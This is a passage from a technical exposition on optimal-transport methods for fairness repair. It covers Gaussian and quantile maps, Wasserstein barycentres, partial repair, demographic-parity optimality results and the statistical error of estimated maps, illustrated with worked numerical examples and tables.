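Heavy tails cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the two groups again have equal means and covariances, but group 1 follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with many more extreme values. The map is again the identity. For any weighted sum of the features, 15.9% of group 0 and 9.1% of group 1 lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. The shares more than three standard deviations above the mean are 0.13% and 0.69%.

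Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026), in *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, work out what such a difference in tails costs. For two elliptical groups,

W₂² = (squared distance between the means) + (covariance term) + Γ,

where Γ is zero if the two distributions of lengths agree after scaling and positive if they do not. For a normal group and a t group with three degrees of freedom, they put Γ between about 0.77 and 0.79 in two dimensions, depending on the covariances. If the groups share a covariance matrix, that is about a fifth of the total variance of 4 in their set-up. With 100 features and a total variance of 10,000, one of their cases gives about 3,300, or a third. The mismatch thus takes up a larger share of the total variance as the number of features grows.

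Correcting everyone's length first and then applying the linear map aligns the two groups, including their tails, but does not in general minimize the transport cost. Ansari and Rüschendorf obtain an explicit optimal map only when Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2) is a multiple of the identity, or equivalently when Σ₁ is a multiple of Σ₀⁻¹. Two groups with identical covariance matrices meet this condition only if every direction has the same variance. For the other cases, they give upper and lower bounds on Γ that are quick to compute and in many settings close more than 80% of the gap left by earlier bounds.

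### Moving part of the way

A lender may not want to move people's data the whole distance. Partial repair moves each point a fraction t of the way to its repaired position, so the rule becomes T_t(x) = (1 − t)x + tT(x). On centred data this is the matrix (1 − t)I + tA, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix is symmetric and positive definite and the rule is affine, so a normal group 0 stays normal at every stage, with

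mean (1 − t)μ₀ + tμ₁ and covariance ((1 − t)I + tA) Σ₀ ((1 − t)I + tA).

Takatsu's *On Wasserstein geometry of the space of Gaussian measures* (2008) gives this formula and credits it to a 1997 paper by McCann, after whom the path is named.

In the two-feature example, moving halfway multiplies centred values by [[1, 0.25], [0.25, 1]]. The covariance becomes [[4.06, 1.25], [1.25, 1.25]], and the correlation rises from 0 to 0.55, compared with 0.86 after a full move. The person at (2, 1) moves to (2.75, 2.5) instead of (3.5, 4).

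The path runs at constant speed. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) states this as W₂(μ_s, μ_t) = |t − s| W₂(μ₀, μ₁), where μ_t is the distribution after a fraction t of the move. A person's positions at stages s and t differ by (t − s)(T(x) − x), so pairing each person with themselves gives a mean squared distance of (t − s)² W₂(μ₀, μ₁)². No pairing can give a smaller one, because the distances from μ₀ to μ_s, μ_s to μ_t and μ_t to μ₁ would then add up to less than W₂(μ₀, μ₁), which would violate the triangle inequality.

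Moving a fraction t therefore removes the same fraction of the W₂ distance, and the squared cost is only t² of the full amount. Acceptance rates follow a different schedule. For the test scores N(50, 10²) and N(60, 5²), with group 0 moving towards group 1 and a pass mark of 60, which half of group 1 reach, the figures are:

| Fraction moved | Group 0 after the move | Group 0 above 60 | Gap to group 1 | Average squared move |
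|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N(50, 10²) | 15.9% | 34.1 points | 0 |
| 0.25 | N(52.5, 8.75²) | 19.6% | 30.4 points | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | N(55, 7.5²) | 25.2% | 24.8 points | 31.3 |
| 0.75 | N(57.5, 6.25²) | 34.5% | 15.5 points | 70.3 |
| 1 | N(60, 5²) | 50% | 0 | 125 |

Moving halfway has a quarter of the transport cost of the full move and closes only about a quarter of the gap at this mark. Choosing t to reach a target acceptance ratio requires computing the acceptance rates at the relevant marks, because they cannot be determined from the W₂ distance.

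Moving everyone halfway also differs from moving half the people all the way. Chewi and colleagues note that the path differs from a mixture of the two densities. If a coin toss decided which members of group 0 received the full repair, the group's scores would follow a mixture of N(50, 10²) and N(60, 5²). Their mean would be 55, as in the halfway move, but their standard deviation would be 9.4 instead of 7.5, and people with equal scores would be treated differently by chance.

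### One group as the target, or a barycentre

So far group 1 has stood still. That choice is convenient, because only one group's data change, but it treats group 1's distribution as the standard and makes group 0 do all the moving. The usual alternative is a barycentre. Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, define it by analogy with the ordinary average, which is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to a set of points. Given groups with distributions ν_z and positive weights λ_z that add up to 1, the barycentre is the distribution ν that minimises

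Σ_z λ_z W₂²(ν_z, ν).

They prove that a barycentre always exists if the variances are finite, and that it is unique if at least one of the groups has a density. Xu and Strohmer justify using the barycentre in fairness work with the same analogy. Replacing several points with their average removes the differences between them with the least total movement, and here each point is a whole distribution.

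With two groups, Agueh and Carlier show that the barycentre lies on the path described above, a fraction λ₁ of the way from group 0 to group 1. Group 0 then travels a distance λ₁W₂ and group 1 travels λ₀W₂, so the weighted average of the squared moves is (λ₀λ₁² + λ₁λ₀²)W₂² = λ₀λ₁W₂². If only group 0 moves, all the way to group 1, the average is λ₀W₂².

Suppose group 0 makes up 20% of test takers, and let the weights be the population shares. Each target below gives demographic parity at every pass mark.

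| Target | Distribution | Average squared move per person |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | N(50, 10²) | 100 |
| Group 1 | N(60, 5²) | 25 |
| Barycentre | N(58, 6²) | 20 |

The barycentre has the lowest total transport cost by definition, but it changes the minority's scores more than the majority's, by a root mean square of 8.9 points against 2.2. With weights of one half each, the target would be N(55, 7.5²) and both groups would move by 5.6 points, at a total cost of 31.3 per person. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding how much each group's data change. The choice also affects people who started with equal scores. With population weights, a 55 in group 0 becomes 61, while a 55 in group 1 becomes 52.

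Moving each group a fraction t of the way along its path to the barycentre partially repairs both groups and shrinks the W₂ distance between them to 1 − t times its original value. Xu and Strohmer prove that, when the data are a model's predictions, these paths give the best possible trade-off between squared prediction error and the average distance between groups.

With three or more groups, the distances between groups can shrink more slowly. Takatsu shows that the space of Gaussians, with W₂ as its distance, has non-negative curvature, like the surface of a sphere. If two points on a sphere each move halfway to a third point, they end up more than half their original distance apart. Similarly, a partial repair by a fraction t leaves two groups at least 1 − t of their original distance apart, and sometimes more. The curvature disappears if all the covariance matrices have the same principal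 axes. W₂ is then the straight-line distance between lists of means and standard deviations along those axes.

### Computing the barycentre of several Gaussians

For Gaussian groups the barycentre is Gaussian too, and its mean is the weighted average of the group means. The covariance takes more work, but one observation leads to an equation for it. Let Σ be a candidate covariance and let A_z be the matrix of the Gaussian map from N(0, Σ) to the centred distribution of group z. A point x of the candidate then has a counterpart A_z x in each group. If the weighted average of the counterparts were somewhere other than x, shifting x to that average would bring it closer to them in total squared distance, and the candidate could not be the barycentre. So Σ_z λ_z A_z must be the identity. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) on both sides gives

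Σ = Σ_z λ_z (Σ^(1/2) Σ_z Σ^(1/2))^(1/2),

where the symbol Σ_z in front of λ_z is a sum over groups and the one inside the brackets is the covariance of group z.

Knott and Smith had suggested this equation in 1994 without proving that a solution exists or is unique. Agueh and Carlier proved both, and showed that the solution is the barycentre. The unknown appears on both sides, inside matrix square roots, and in general the equation has no closed-form solution.

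Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues turned the argument about counterparts into an algorithm. Start from any positive definite matrix S₀. At each step, compute the Gaussian maps from N(0, Sₙ) to all the groups, average them with the weights λ_z, and apply the average map to N(0, Sₙ). The new covariance is

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ^(−1/2) (Σ_z λ_z (Sₙ^(1/2) Σ_z Sₙ^(1/2))^(1/2))² Sₙ^(−1/2).

The barycentre minimises a weighted sum of squared distances, V. Each step lowers V by at least the squared W₂ distance between the old and new candidates, so V keeps falling until the candidate stops moving. They prove that the sequence converges to the barycentre from every starting point, provided that at least one group's covariance matrix is positive definite. After the first step, the total variance, tr Sₙ, never decreases. Its limit is at most the weighted average of the groups' total variances, with equality only if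 all the groups have the same covariance.

They tested the method on random covariance matrices, with 1,000 repetitions for each combination of the number of features and the number of groups, and stopped when a step lowered V by less than 10⁻¹⁰. They compared it with a simpler scheme from 2002, which had no proof of convergence. That scheme inserts the current matrix into the right side of the equation and takes the result as the next matrix.

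| Features | Groups | Average steps, new method | Average steps, simpler scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 16.4 | 32.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 31.8 | 185.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 13.5 | 26.5 |

In their plots, the progress per step shrank exponentially, which suggests fast convergence, but they left a proof of the rate for later. Each step needs a matrix square root for every group, so adding groups increases the computation per step even when it reduces the number of steps.

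With two groups, the path formula gives the barycentre without iteration. In the two-feature example with equal weights, the barycentre's covariance is the halfway matrix [[4.06, 1.25], [1.25, 1.25]]. Its total variance is 5.31, below the two groups' average of 5.63. The difference equals the average squared distance that points must move to match the barycentre's covariance.

If all the covariance matrices commute, meaning that the groups share their principal axes, the solution for any number of groups is

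Σ = (Σ_z λ_z Σ_z^(1/2))².

When the groups' covariances share the same axes, the barycentre averages standard deviations along each axis, not variances. Two equally weighted groups with covariances diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 4) have standard deviations of 3 and 1 on the first feature and 1 and 2 on the second, so the barycentre has 2 and 1.5, and its covariance is diag(4, 2.25). Starting from the identity, the new method reached this covariance in one step, while the simpler scheme took 14. After a third group with covariance [[2, 1], [1, 2]] was added, the groups no longer shared axes, and the new method needed five steps.

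These results carry over to elliptical groups that share a distribution of lengths, and their barycentre belongs to the same family. For groups of other shapes, a Gaussian map to the Gaussian barycentre matches only means and covariances. The general algorithm, which uses exact transport maps instead of Gaussian ones, is not guaranteed to reach the barycentre. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues construct four distributions, each spread over small discs around three corners of a square, for which the algorithm has two fixed points, so at least one of them is not the barycentre.

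Even in the Gaussian case, moving groups to a common target can change which people correspond to each other. Suppose we pair a person in group 0 with a person in group 1 when both land on the same repaired point. With one feature, or with only two groups, the optimal map between groups 0 and 1 gives the same pairs. With three or more groups and several features it may not, because following one optimal map by another does not in general give an optimal map. The pairing between groups 0 and 1 then depends on the data of the other groups as well.

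## 2015 to 2020: repairing one feature or one score at a time

Transport entered fairness research through employment law. US regulators use an 80% rule, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's acceptance rate is below 80% of another's. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2015), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues asked whether any decision rule using a given table of features could break the 80% rule, and how to change the table so that none could.

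### Testing whether the data reveal the group

Feldman and colleagues' test trains a model to guess each person's group from the other features. The test scores the model by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups, which is 50% for blind guessing whatever the groups' sizes. They prove that a table allows a violation of the 80% rule exactly when some model can guess the group with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the minority that the decision rule accepts.

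To see why, we can use a decision rule to guess each person's group, labelling everyone it accepts "majority" and everyone it rejects "minority". The guess is wrong about the share β of the minority that the rule accepts. If the rule breaks the 80% rule, it accepts at least 1.25β of the majority, so the guess is wrong about at most 1 − 1.25β of them. The average of the two error rates is therefore at most 1/2 − β/8. In reverse, the argument turns a good guess into a decision rule that breaks the 80% rule.

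Whether a feature passes the test can depend on how selective the lender is. In the earlier case of one normal feature whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the best guess of a person's group has a balanced error rate of 46%. If the lender accepts 40% of the lower group, the threshold is 45% and the feature passes. The same cutoff accepts 48% of the other group, a ratio of 0.84. If the lender accepts only 20% of the lower group, the threshold rises to 47.5% and the feature fails. The cutoff then accepts 26% of the other group, and the ratio is 0.77.

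The theorem is about the best possible guess, so data may pass the test only because the model guessing the group is too weak to find a pattern that a stronger one would find. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues show in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* that the lowest possible balanced error rate is ½(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of feature values. The test therefore measures total variation distance rather than W₂, which causes problems for partial repair.

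### Quantile repair

To repair a feature, Feldman and colleagues find each person's rank within their own group, look up the value at that rank in every group, and replace the person's value with the median of those values. With two groups, they use the midpoint of the two values. In their made-up example, women's test scores follow N(550, 100²) and men's follow N(400, 50²), so the repaired scores of both follow N(475, 75²). A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, and both receive 625.

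For normal features, quantile repair is the one-feature Gaussian map to the halfway barycentre. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) calls that target widely adopted. Quantile repair uses ranks instead of means and standard deviations, so unlike the Gaussian map it works for a distribution of any shape. With three or more groups, the median gives a slightly different target from the barycentre because it minimises the total distance moved instead of the total squared distance. If the groups' values at some rank are 40, 50 and 90, the median is 50 and the equal-weight barycentre has 60.

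Feldman and colleagues prove that the repaired feature has the same distribution in every group and that people keep their order within their group. They repair a table one column at a time, leave the outcomes used for training as they are, and discard categorical features with no natural order, such as occupation. For partial repair, they either move each value a fraction of the way to its fully repaired value, as described earlier, or move it part of the way there through the ranked list of the groups' values. The second method can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but the two methods performed similarly in their experiments.

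How much usefulness the data lost in repair depended heavily on the dataset. Feldman et al. (2015) measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome. On census records of 48,842 people, where the task was to predict an income above $50,000 and the groups were men and women, full repair lowered usefulness from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, with groups split at age 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. They suspect that the difference lies in the datasets themselves, and they point out that lower accuracy may be the right result if the recorded outcomes came from discriminatory decisions.

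### What separate repair misses

Quantile repair equalizes the distribution of each feature separately, but parity for every model requires the joint distributions to match. Suppose two features are standard normal in both groups, with a correlation of 0.5 in group 0 and −0.5 in group 1. Quantile repair changes nothing, because each feature already has the same distribution in both groups. But the sum x₁ + x₂ has variance 3 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so a model that accepts everyone with a sum above 2 accepts 12.4% of group 0 and 2.3% of group 1.

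Both covariance matrices have the same principal axes, along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The standard deviations along them are 1.225 and 0.707 in group 0 and the reverse in group 1. The equal-weight barycentre averages these to 0.966 on both axes, so its covariance is 0.933 times the identity. The maps onto it are

group 0: [[1.077, −0.289], [−0.289, 1.077]],
group 1: [[1.077, 0.289], [0.289, 1.077]].

A person at (1, 1) moves to (0.79, 0.79) from group 0 and to (1.37, 1.37) from group 1.

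| Rule | Group 0, separate repair | Group 1, separate repair | Both groups, joint repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| x₁ + x₂ above 2 | 12.4% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| x₁ − x₂ above 2 | 2.3% | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| Both features above 1 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The predictability test would detect the problem. After separate repair, the best model predicts group 0 when the two features have the same sign and group 1 otherwise, and is right two thirds of the time. No model can do better than chance after joint repair.

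### Repairing the features jointly

Del Barrio and colleagues move whole rows of features to the barycentre. To support this choice of target, they prove that repair raises the error rate of the best possible yes-or-no rule by at most 2√2 K times the root mean square distance that the rows move. Here K is a limit on how fast the probability of a good outcome can change as the features change. The barycentre minimises the distance moved and therefore the bound. They offer this only as guidance, since the actual increase in error may be far below the bound and another target could do better.

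A repair method that doesn't assume normal features can compute the optimal plan between the two groups' finite samples. If the groups differ in size, one person's data may have to go to several destinations. Averaging the destinations gives each person a single new row, but the two repaired groups then no longer match exactly. Splitting each person into several weighted rows gives an exact match, but one applicant can then have copies on both sides of a cutoff.

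They tested this on five numerical features from the census records, with models trained on the original data and applied to a repaired test set of 2,500 people. The ratio below is women's rate of positive predictions divided by men's.

| Model | Repair | Error rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 20.6% | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 |
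| Logistic regression | Joint, with splitting | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | None | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Random forest | Each feature separately | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Random forest | Joint, with splitting | 20.5% | 1.00 |

Joint repair had lower error than separate repair with both models. The evidence that it was also fairer is weaker. Its ratio is exactly 1 because the construction makes the two repaired samples identical, and the 95% confidence intervals for separate repair also include 1. Separate repair removed most of the disparity on these five features, although the correlation example shows that this is not guaranteed.

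A plan between two samples also does not specify how to repair a new applicant's data. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) extends the repair to new people by interpolating between the sample points. The Gaussian map does not have this problem because its formula applies to any x.

Del Barrio and colleagues also found that partial repair can leave the groups fully distinguishable. Suppose one feature is spread evenly between 2 and 3 in group 0 and between −3 and −2 in group 1. Moving everyone 80% of the way to the barycentre puts group 0 between 0 and 1 and group 1 between −1 and 0. The W₂ distance falls from 5 to 1, but the sign of the feature still reveals everyone's group. Their alternative is random repair, the coin toss described earlier, in which each person moves all the way with probability λ and otherwise not at all. The total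 variation distance is then at most 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.8 any rule for guessing the group from the repaired feature has a balanced error rate of at least 40%.

On the census data, they looked for the smallest λ that satisfied the 80% rule by their confidence-interval criterion. For logistic regression, random repair needed a λ of 0.3 and had an error of 20.7%, while moving everyone part of the way needed 0.55 and had an error of 21.4%. For the random forest, both methods needed 0.5, and random repair again had the lower error, 19.3% against 20.8%.

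### Moving a score part of the way

Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, apply partial repair mainly to scores produced by a model. Their parameter θ is the fraction of the distance that a group's scores move towards the barycentre, and they interpret it as a judgement about what causes the differences between groups. A decision maker sets θ to 0 if they think the raw scores are accurate, and to 1 if they think the groups are equal and bias produced the differences. Each group can have its own θ, so the scores of a group that faces several kinds of bias can be moved further than those of other groups.

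They prove that the optimal maps to the barycentre best preserve the differences between members of the same group, among all choices of common target and maps.

Their example is a college that admits the top-scoring half of its applicants, who come from two groups of equal size. Raw scores run from 0 to 0.5 in group A and have the same shape from 0.5 to 1 in group B, so the college admits all of B and none of A. At θ = 1, both groups' scores run from 0.25 to 0.75 and the college admits half of each. Because the groups start so far apart, parity moves the best applicant in A and the worst in B, who both started at about 0.5, to opposite ends of the new range, 0.75 and 0.25.

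In practice, the repair worked much less well for some groups than the theory predicts. Zehlike and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in six equally large groups and found the rank at which each group first held at least 80% of its proportional share of places. With a perfect repair, every group would meet that mark at every rank, apart from chance variation. Full repair moved the point from rank 53,000 to rank 5,000 for the least disadvantaged of the three low-scoring groups, but only from 95,000 to 91,000 for the most disadvantaged. They attribute the shortfall to precision lost in approximating continuous distributions with a finite computation, and they advise against using the method to choose the top 10 to 100 people.

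Results on real data were better. Among 21,792 US law students, Black students' share of the top 500 admission test scores was less than a fifth of their share of all students. After full repair, the two shares were about equal.

### The best predictor under demographic parity

In 2020, two papers independently proved that moving scores to the barycentre achieves demographic parity with the smallest squared error: *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, by Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, and *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, by Chzhen, Denis and colleagues.

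Let Y be the number to predict, such as a salary, and let f*(x, s) be the average of Y among people with features x in group s. With no fairness requirement, f* has the smallest mean squared error. Let ν_s be the distribution of f* in group s and p_s the group's share of the population. The theorem assumes that each ν_s has a density. It states that demographic parity raises the smallest achievable mean squared error by exactly

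min over ν of Σ_s p_s W₂²(ν_s, ν),

and that the best predictor moves each group's scores to the barycentre, the ν that attains this minimum.

The proof takes three steps. First, the error Y − f* is uncorrelated with every function of the features and the group, so for any predictor g

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f*)² + E(f* − g)².

The squared error depends on g only through the average of (f* − g)². Parity means that g has the same distribution ν in every group. Within group s, each person's pair of values f* and g forms a transport plan between ν_s and ν, so the average of (f* − g)² is at least W₂²(ν_s, ν). Averaging over the groups and minimising over ν gives the lower bound. The optimal maps from the ν_s to the barycentre give a predictor that attains this bound.

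Because scores lie on a line, the predictor has an explicit form:

g*(x, s) = Σ_t p_t Q_t(F_s(f*(x, s))).

F_s gives the rank of a score within group s, and Q_t gives the score at that rank in group t. In Chzhen and colleagues' salary example, two candidates with the same rank in their own groups receive the same salary, which is the average of their market salaries weighted by group size. If the market would pay $40,000 to the candidate from a group making up 40% of candidates and $50,000 to the one from the other 60%, both receive $46,000, and the employer pays the pair $2,000 more in total. The pair's total pay rises whenever the candidate from the larger group has the higher market salary.

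If f* has the same distribution as the earlier test scores, N(50, 10²) in group 0 (20% of people) and N(60, 5²) in group 1 (80%), the barycentre is N(58, 6²). The best fair prediction is then 58 + 0.6(f* − 50) in group 0 and 58 + 1.2(f* − 60) in group 1. Requiring parity adds 20 to the mean squared error, which is the average squared move computed earlier.

In practice, f* and the ranks must be estimated from data. Chzhen and colleagues take any fitted model, then estimate the ranks from one half of each group's sample and the values at those ranks from the other half. Neither half needs recorded outcomes. They add a tiny random number to each score to break ties. For any data and any model, the largest gap in acceptance rates between two groups, over all cutoffs, has an expected value of at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. This bound is 0.19 when N is 1,000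 and 0.06 when N is 10,000, so it is weak for small groups.

The theorem applies only when each person's group is known at the time of prediction, and its exact formula for the extra error covers numerical predictions. For yes-or-no decisions, Le Gouic and colleagues give a bound on the extra error rate, not its exact value. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) uses the same barycentre to equalise acceptance rates at every cutoff.

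The result also applies to feature repair, since a model that runs on perfectly aligned features satisfies demographic parity and so cannot have a lower mean squared error than g*. Xu and Strohmer extend the formula for the added error to models that predict several numbers at once, where ranks no longer give the transport map.

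## 2016 to 2026: computing and estimating the map from data

The formulas so far assume that the means and covariances of the two groups are known. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them from a sample of people in each group, so the map is also an estimate. It can be inaccurate when there are many features or few people.

### The procedure

1. Put the features on comparable scales, for example by dividing each column by its standard deviation in the whole population.
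2. Compute the mean vector and the covariance matrix of each group.
3. Add a small multiple of the identity matrix to each covariance matrix, so that every eigenvalue is positive.
4. Compute the matrix square roots and multiply them to get A.
5. Apply T(x) = μ₁ + A(x − μ₀) to every member of group 0, including people who join the table later.

Step 4 usually uses eigendecomposition, which writes a symmetric matrix as UDUᵀ, where U is a rotation and D is diagonal. The square root is then UD^(1/2)Uᵀ and the inverse square root is UD^(−1/2)Uᵀ. The formula requires decomposing both Σ₀ and Σ₀^(1/2)Σ₁Σ₀^(1/2).

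A Cholesky factor can replace the first of these. If Σ₀ = GGᵀ, then

A = (Gᵀ)⁻¹ (GᵀΣ₁G)^(1/2) G⁻¹

is symmetric and positive definite and satisfies AΣ₀A = Σ₁, so it is the same A as before. Yun and Zemel (2025), in *Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem*, recommend this freedom of choice because Cholesky factors are faster and more stable to compute than square roots.

Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, put the number of operations needed to estimate the map on the order of (n₀ + n₁)d² + d³ for groups of n₀ and n₁ people with d features. The first term is for computing the covariances and the second for the matrix square roots. With 100,000 people and 100 features, the covariances take about a thousand times as many operations as the square roots. Repairing a new person's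 features then takes about d² multiplications, or 10,000 in this case.

### The same idea in domain adaptation

Much of the practical experience with such maps comes from domain adaptation, where a model trained on labelled data from one source has to work on unlabelled data from another. For example, a program trained to recognise objects in shop photographs might have to recognise them in webcam images. The two sources correspond to the two groups, but the aim is accuracy on the second source rather than parity.

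The best-known method is CORAL (correlation alignment), which Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) introduced in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*. It standardises each feature, then multiplies the source data by Σ₀^(−1/2) to remove the correlations (whitening) and by Σ₁^(1/2) to add the target's correlations (recolouring). The method takes four lines of MATLAB. With 795 source images, 2,817 target images and 4,096 features, it ran in under a minute on a laptop.

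CORAL only matches moments. Its map is Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₀^(−1/2), the popular map from image processing, which equals the optimal map only when the two covariance matrices share their principal axes. Sun and colleagues derive it by minimising the difference between the covariance matrices of the transformed source and the target. Every map of the form Σ₁^(1/2)QΣ₀^(−1/2), with Q orthogonal, makes this difference zero, so the criterion is no reason to choose CORAL's map over the optimal map or any other map of this form.

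The best comparison of the Gaussian transport map and CORAL is *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 methods on eight real datasets of images, text, tables and brain signals. It tuned each method without the target's labels, since a real user would not have them. The Gaussian transport map had the best average rank, 4.06, and CORAL came second with 5.08. Exact transport between the two samples, which can produce a nonlinear map, ranked 10.21, only slightly better than training on the source with no adaptation, at 10.66.

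| Dataset | No adaptation | CORAL | Gaussian transport map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 59% | 73% | 82% |
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 62% | 64% |
| Brain signals | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Mushrooms | 72% | 72% | 76% |
| Office objects | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| Product reviews | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Phishing websites | 91% | 92% | 91% |

The gains are large on a few datasets and close to zero on the rest. On simulated data where the sources differed only in class proportions, the Gaussian map lowered accuracy from 85% to 73%, because it moved members of one class towards the other to match the sources' overall means and covariances. The same problem would arise for two social groups with different rates of the outcome.

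### How far the estimate is from the true map

With one normal feature and n people in each group, the repaired value of someone z standard deviations from the group 0 mean has a standard error of about σ₁√((2 + z²)/n). For the test scores N(50, 10²) and N(60, 5²) with 100 people in each group, a person at the group 0 mean gets a repaired score of 60 with a standard error of 0.7, and a person who scored 30 gets 50 with a standard error of 1.2. With 10,000 people in each group, both errors are ten times smaller. The survey *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) describes how to estimate such errors for one feature with a distribution of any shape by bootstrap, recomputing the map on many random resamples of the data.

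For several features, Flamary and colleagues proved the first bound on the error. Let λ_max be the largest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix Σ and define its effective rank as r = tr Σ/λ_max. This is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and d if it is the same in every direction. Write n for the size of the smaller group and T̂ for the estimated map. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) − 1/n₀,

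E‖T̂(X) − T(X)‖ ≤ K √r₀ × max(√(r₀/n₀), √(r₁/n₁), √(t/n), t/n),

where the average is over new members X of group 0 and K is a constant. The theorem assumes that group 0 has at least d members, that group 1 has at least some multiple of r₁ members, that neither distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, and that all eigenvalues of both covariance matrices lie between two fixed positive numbers. Incomes and debts often break the assumption about tails.

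The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group sizes, so quadrupling both groups halves it. The exponent does not depend on the number of features, and Flamary and colleagues call the rate dimension-free, but the assumption about eigenvalues forces the effective rank to grow in proportion to the number of features. With d uncorrelated features of equal variance, the bound is proportional to d/√n, while a typical person's distance from the mean is proportional to √d. The relative error is therefore of order √(d/n), so doubling the number of features requires twice as many people to keep the same relative error.

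The error bound depends on the condition number κ of each covariance matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. In the more detailed bound in their appendix, the error in estimating Σ₀ is multiplied by κ(Σ₀)κ(Σ₁), among other factors, when it carries over to A. The bound holds only when n₀ exceeds some multiple of κ(Σ₀)²r₀. Two standardised features with a correlation of 0.8 have a condition number of 9, and with a correlation of 0.99 it is 199. Near-duplicate columns, such as monthly and annual income from slightly different forms, can make the estimate much less reliable. These are upper bounds, and the actual error may be far smaller.

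In simulations with 2, 10 and 100 normally distributed features, the error fell at the predicted rate. Flamary and colleagues also tried to recover a motion blur that they had applied to images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The general linear map did badly with fewer images than pixels and reached the predicted rate at about 1,000 images. A map restricted to blurs, which has far fewer parameters to estimate, did well with about ten images or more.

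*Optimal Transport with Heterogeneously Missing Data* (2025) estimates the W₂ distance between two Gaussians from incomplete tables, using a covariance estimator that corrects for how often each value is missing. Its error bound again depends on the effective rank rather than directly on the number of features. The result covers the distance but not the map.

### Groups with few members

A small group can make the estimated map inaccurate well before the formula breaks down. For example, if d = 100 independent features have variance 1 in both groups, the true map leaves everyone where they are. If group 1 is so large that its covariance is known almost exactly, the estimated matrix A is the inverse square root of group 0's sample covariance. Every true eigenvalue of group 0's covariance is 1, but by a 1967 result of Marčenko and Pastur, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread over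 roughly the range from (1 − √(d/n₀))² to (1 + √(d/n₀))².

| Members of group 0 | Smallest and largest estimated eigenvalue | Average variance of a repaired feature among new members |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.81 and 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 and 1.73 | 1.11 |
| 400 | 0.25 and 2.25 | 1.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 and 2.91 | 2.03 |
| 125 | 0.01 and 3.59 | 5.39 |

The correct value in the last column is 1. With 125 members, some estimated eigenvalues are too small by chance. The inverse square root turns these into large stretches, so the map moves new people a long way in directions where the groups do not differ. The error is not visible in the 125 people used for the estimate, because their covariance after the map matches the target exactly.

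The sample covariance of a group with n₀ members has at most n₀ − 1 positive eigenvalues. A group of 80 people with 100 features therefore has at least 21 directions with no variance, and the inverse square root of its sample covariance does not exist. Categorical columns can cause the same problem in a group of any size. If a table codes occupation as one yes-or-no column per occupation, the columns always add up to 1, and the analyst has to drop one.

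A linear map can still exist in such cases, but possibly only from the larger group to the smaller one. Yun and Zemel prove that an optimal linear map from one Gaussian to another exists exactly when the first varies in at least as many directions as the second. This relaxes the older condition that group 1 vary only in directions in which group 0 also varies. With 1,000 features, 300 people in group 0 and 2,000 in group 1, there is a map from group 1 to group 0 but not from group 0 to group 1. The map squeezes the large group into the 299 directions in which the small sample varies, which is rarely desirable.

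#### Shrinkage

The usual remedy is step 3 of the procedure. Flamary and colleagues replace each sample covariance Σ̂ with (1 − α)Σ̂ + αI, and Sun and colleagues use Σ̂ + λI. Multiplying both groups' covariances by the same factor doesn't change the map, so the two methods give the same map when λ = α/(1 − α). But Flamary and colleagues set α = 10⁻⁶ for the digit images, while Sun and colleagues set λ = 1 for CORAL, which is equivalent to α = ½.

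The tiny value makes the matrix invertible but does little else. If the sample of group 0 has no variance in some direction and group 1 has variance 1, then with α = 10⁻⁶ the map stretches that direction by a factor of about 1,000. A new member of group 0 who deviates from the others by 0.01 in that direction then ends up with a deviation of about 10.

A large λ reduces the noise, but the map no longer matches the covariances. If a direction has variance 0.1 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, then with λ = 1 the map raises group 0's variance only to 0.18, and a model could still use that direction to tell the groups apart. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed for λ between 0 and 1 on two object recognition tasks. This suggests that the choice of λ may matter little for domain adaptation, but it doesn't show how sensitive parity is to λ. Statisticians can also use the data to set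 the amount of regularization, as Ledoit and Wolf did in an estimator published in 2004. *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) continues that line of work.

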